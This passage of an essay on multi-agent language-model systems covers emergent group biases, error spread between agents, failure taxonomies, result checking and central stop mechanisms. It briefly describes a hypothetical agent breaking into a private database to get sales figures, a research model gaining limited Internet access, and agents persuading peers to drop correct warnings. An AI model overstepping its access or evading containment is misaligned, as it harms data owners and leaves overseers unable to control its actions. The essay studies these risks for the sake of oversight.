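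Individual preferences explain part of this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they strongly favoured A from the start, and the group always settled on A. But groups also developed preferences that single agents had not shown. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of their first games, which is consistent with no preference. Their second choices were also balanced. They nearly always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch.

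The balance disappeared in the third game. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, agents chose M 56.3% of the time. Each agent was then more likely to meet one playing M, so the small advantage grew until nearly all of them used M.

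Ashery and colleagues conclude that the bias is hard to deduce from agents in isolation, and that developers should test groups as well as individuals. But the agents they call unbiased were unbiased with an empty memory. The local rule includes how an agent responds to its history, so a tester who gave one agent the right two-game histories would have found the imbalance without assembling a group. With two letters and a memory of five games, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 full histories, few enough to test. With ten letters there are 100⁵, or ten billion, so although the group's bias follows from the local rule, the rule soon becomes too large to examine in full.

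In some groups, a few stubborn agents could also overturn an established convention. The researchers added agents that always played one letter to groups that had all agreed on the other. The number needed depended on which letter the group had started with and, above all, on the model. With Llama 3, as few as 2% of the agents were enough, or one agent in a group of 48. With Llama 2, it could take 67%. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any stubborn agents.

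Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the thresholds matter less than how widely they varied. A group of agents may behave quite differently when a developer moves it to a new model, even if every prompt stays the same. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends retesting an agent after any software update, including a new model version.

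### Whether errors multiply in a team

Agents that work as a team can also pass on or add to each other's mistakes. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple limit. Suppose n agents work on separate parts of a task, each makes an error with probability p, independently of the others, and a single surviving error ruins the result. The team then fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n,

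which is never more than n × p. Four agents that each err 5% of the time fail together 18.5% of the time. If a coordinator catches three errors in four, each agent's effective error rate drops to 1.25% and the team's to 4.9%, about the same as for one agent alone.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams of different designs on six kinds of task, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and gave each team about the same computing budget as a single agent. In *independent* teams, a program simply joined the agents' answers. In *decentralised* teams, the agents debated until they reached a consensus. In *centralised* teams, one agent divided up the work and checked the results. *Hybrid* teams added some direct discussion between the other agents to this centralised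 design.

The study is best known for the claim that errors grow 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work results from poor coordination. They do not compare how often teams fail, since a single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks and no team could fail 17 times as often.

| Team design | Tasks completed | Failures, compared with one agent | Growth of errors in work records |
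|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The third column is calculated from the average completion rates, while Kim and colleagues put the ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The differences are modest on either calculation, and the growth of errors did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

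The study is weak evidence that a team needs a central coordinator, because decentralised teams did about as well as centralised ones on average. Independent teams, in which no agent saw another's work and nothing compared the answers, did badly. The type of task mattered much more. On financial analysis, where agents could study different documents at the same time, centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent and decentralised teams did 75% better. On a planning task in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

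Kim and colleagues also built a formula to predict these results. It correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations of task and model held back for testing. It was much less accurate at predicting how well a team would do, accounting for only about 37% of the variation in success, and it did poorly on kinds of task it had not been fitted to. A designer can use such a formula to choose between teams, but not to guarantee what any one team will do.

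Discussion between agents can spread errors as well as correct them. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in one agent's instructions and tracked how many others adopted it. In its model, each colleague that repeats the error gives an agent another chance to accept it. If one colleague persuades an agent 30% of the time, three colleagues persuade it 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time. Above a certain threshold, a single error can spread rapidly through the team, much as an epidemic grows when each case causes more than one other. The threshold depends on who reads whose messages and how readily agents correct themselves.

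### Why teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in seven popular frameworks for building teams of language-model agents. Experts studied 150 records of teams at work and derived 14 types of failure. They agreed closely on how to classify examples, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A language model then helped label more than 1,600 records.

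The 14 types of failure fall into three groups. Some come from the design of the system, as when an agent disobeys its task description or repeats a step. Others arise between agents, as when one ignores what another told it or guesses instead of asking for clarification. The rest occur in checking, when the team accepts a wrong result or stops too early. Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), conclude that better models alone will not remove all of these failures, because even capable people fail in a badly organised group.

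That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence came from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. Newer work confirms part of it. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 failed discussions about medicine, coding, finance and other subjects. The discussions failed more often because agents left a mistake uncorrected or agreed on the wrong answer than because of mistakes in the first round. Many failures began when agents first saw each other's replies. In some discussions, one agent had the right answer until the others persuaded it to change.

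Other follow-ups suggest that the 14 types are far from complete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected problems that developers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 63% of them fit none of the 14 types. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep their information private. These teams can fail because no agent discovers that another has the ability it needs, a problem that does not arise when all the agents share a workspace. A designer who guards against all 14 types may therefore still miss most of the failures that occur.

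*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is more hopeful about prediction. In its case studies, teams that were organised differently failed in recognisably different ways. Agents that criticised one another's answers abandoned a correct minority view, while agents working in sequence passed on a confident estimate without checking the evidence behind it. The paper concludes that designers can probably predict a team's most likely types of failure from its organisation alone. They could then decide where to put checks, though they still wouldn't know whether a particular run would need them.

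### Checking the result instead of predicting the process

For some tasks, nobody needs to predict what the agents will do, because the result can be checked. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The solution is a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. No method described so far could have predicted the agents' behaviour over that time, but a computer has checked the proof.

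A proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, whatever produced the steps. If thousands of the agents pursued false leads or misled one another, they wasted computing time but did not weaken the proof. This resembles the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted component checks the output of a complicated, untrusted one. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they care about. For instance, a proof about fluids under an outside force does not settle what happens when there is no such force.

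Few tasks have such a precise standard of success. A developer can have a program test whether software runs, but usually needs a person to judge whether a market report is sound. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for teams of agents, found that about 75% of failures were silent, meaning that the team finished normally and gave an answer that looked plausible but was unusable. Only a careful reader would notice. Different language models used as judges gave conflicting accounts of what had gone wrong, even when given the correct answer.

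Checking the result also misses what else the agents did to get it. Suppose a team of agents must find a company's sales figures, and one agent breaks into a private database to get them. The figures are correct, so they would pass a check. The Navier–Stokes proof has raised a similar but milder question. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The computer check shows that the proof is right, but it cannot show where the idea came from.

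Finally, a check is useful only if it comes before the result can do harm. A mathematician can wait to publish a proof until a computer has checked it. A robot that has to brake cannot wait for a long check of its decision, and an agent that has sent a payment may be unable to get the money back.

### Stopping everything from the centre

Operators can use a central stop without predicting the agents' behaviour or defining a correct result. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes a system that can halt the output of any of its models' jobs within 35 seconds of an order. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the Internet. It now trains these models without live Internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them.

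A stop of this kind works however many agents are running and however strangely they interact, provided they all depend on computers the company controls. The agents can divide up the work without a leader, and the company can still cut them all off at once.

The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, so they do not include the time it takes to notice a problem, which may be days if the failure is silent. Even if the order is immediate, 10,000 agents that each act once every ten seconds would take 35,000 actions in that time. Physical systems may allow far less time, as Ariane 5 and the unconscious pilot's F-16 did. Machines like these need an onboard monitor that acts without waiting for an order.

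A stop also cannot undo what agents have already done, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and it has no effect on a copy of an agent running on someone else's computer. When agents belong to many different companies, there may be no central stop, just as nobody can switch off a badly configured network on behalf of the whole Internet. Stopping can also cause harm. A program that writes reports can stop at any point, but a drone in flight needs somewhere to land, and a hospital that relies on agents to schedule operations needs another way to schedule them.

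Neither method offers much protection when a task has no precise standard of success and its effects are quick or permanent. Suppose a team of agents advises patients about their medicines. No program can check in general whether the advice is right, because that depends on facts about the patient that the agents may not have. If two agents persuade a third to drop a correct warning, the team still produces a fluent answer, and nothing flags the error. The patient may take the wrong dose that evening, long before anyone has a reason to halt the system.
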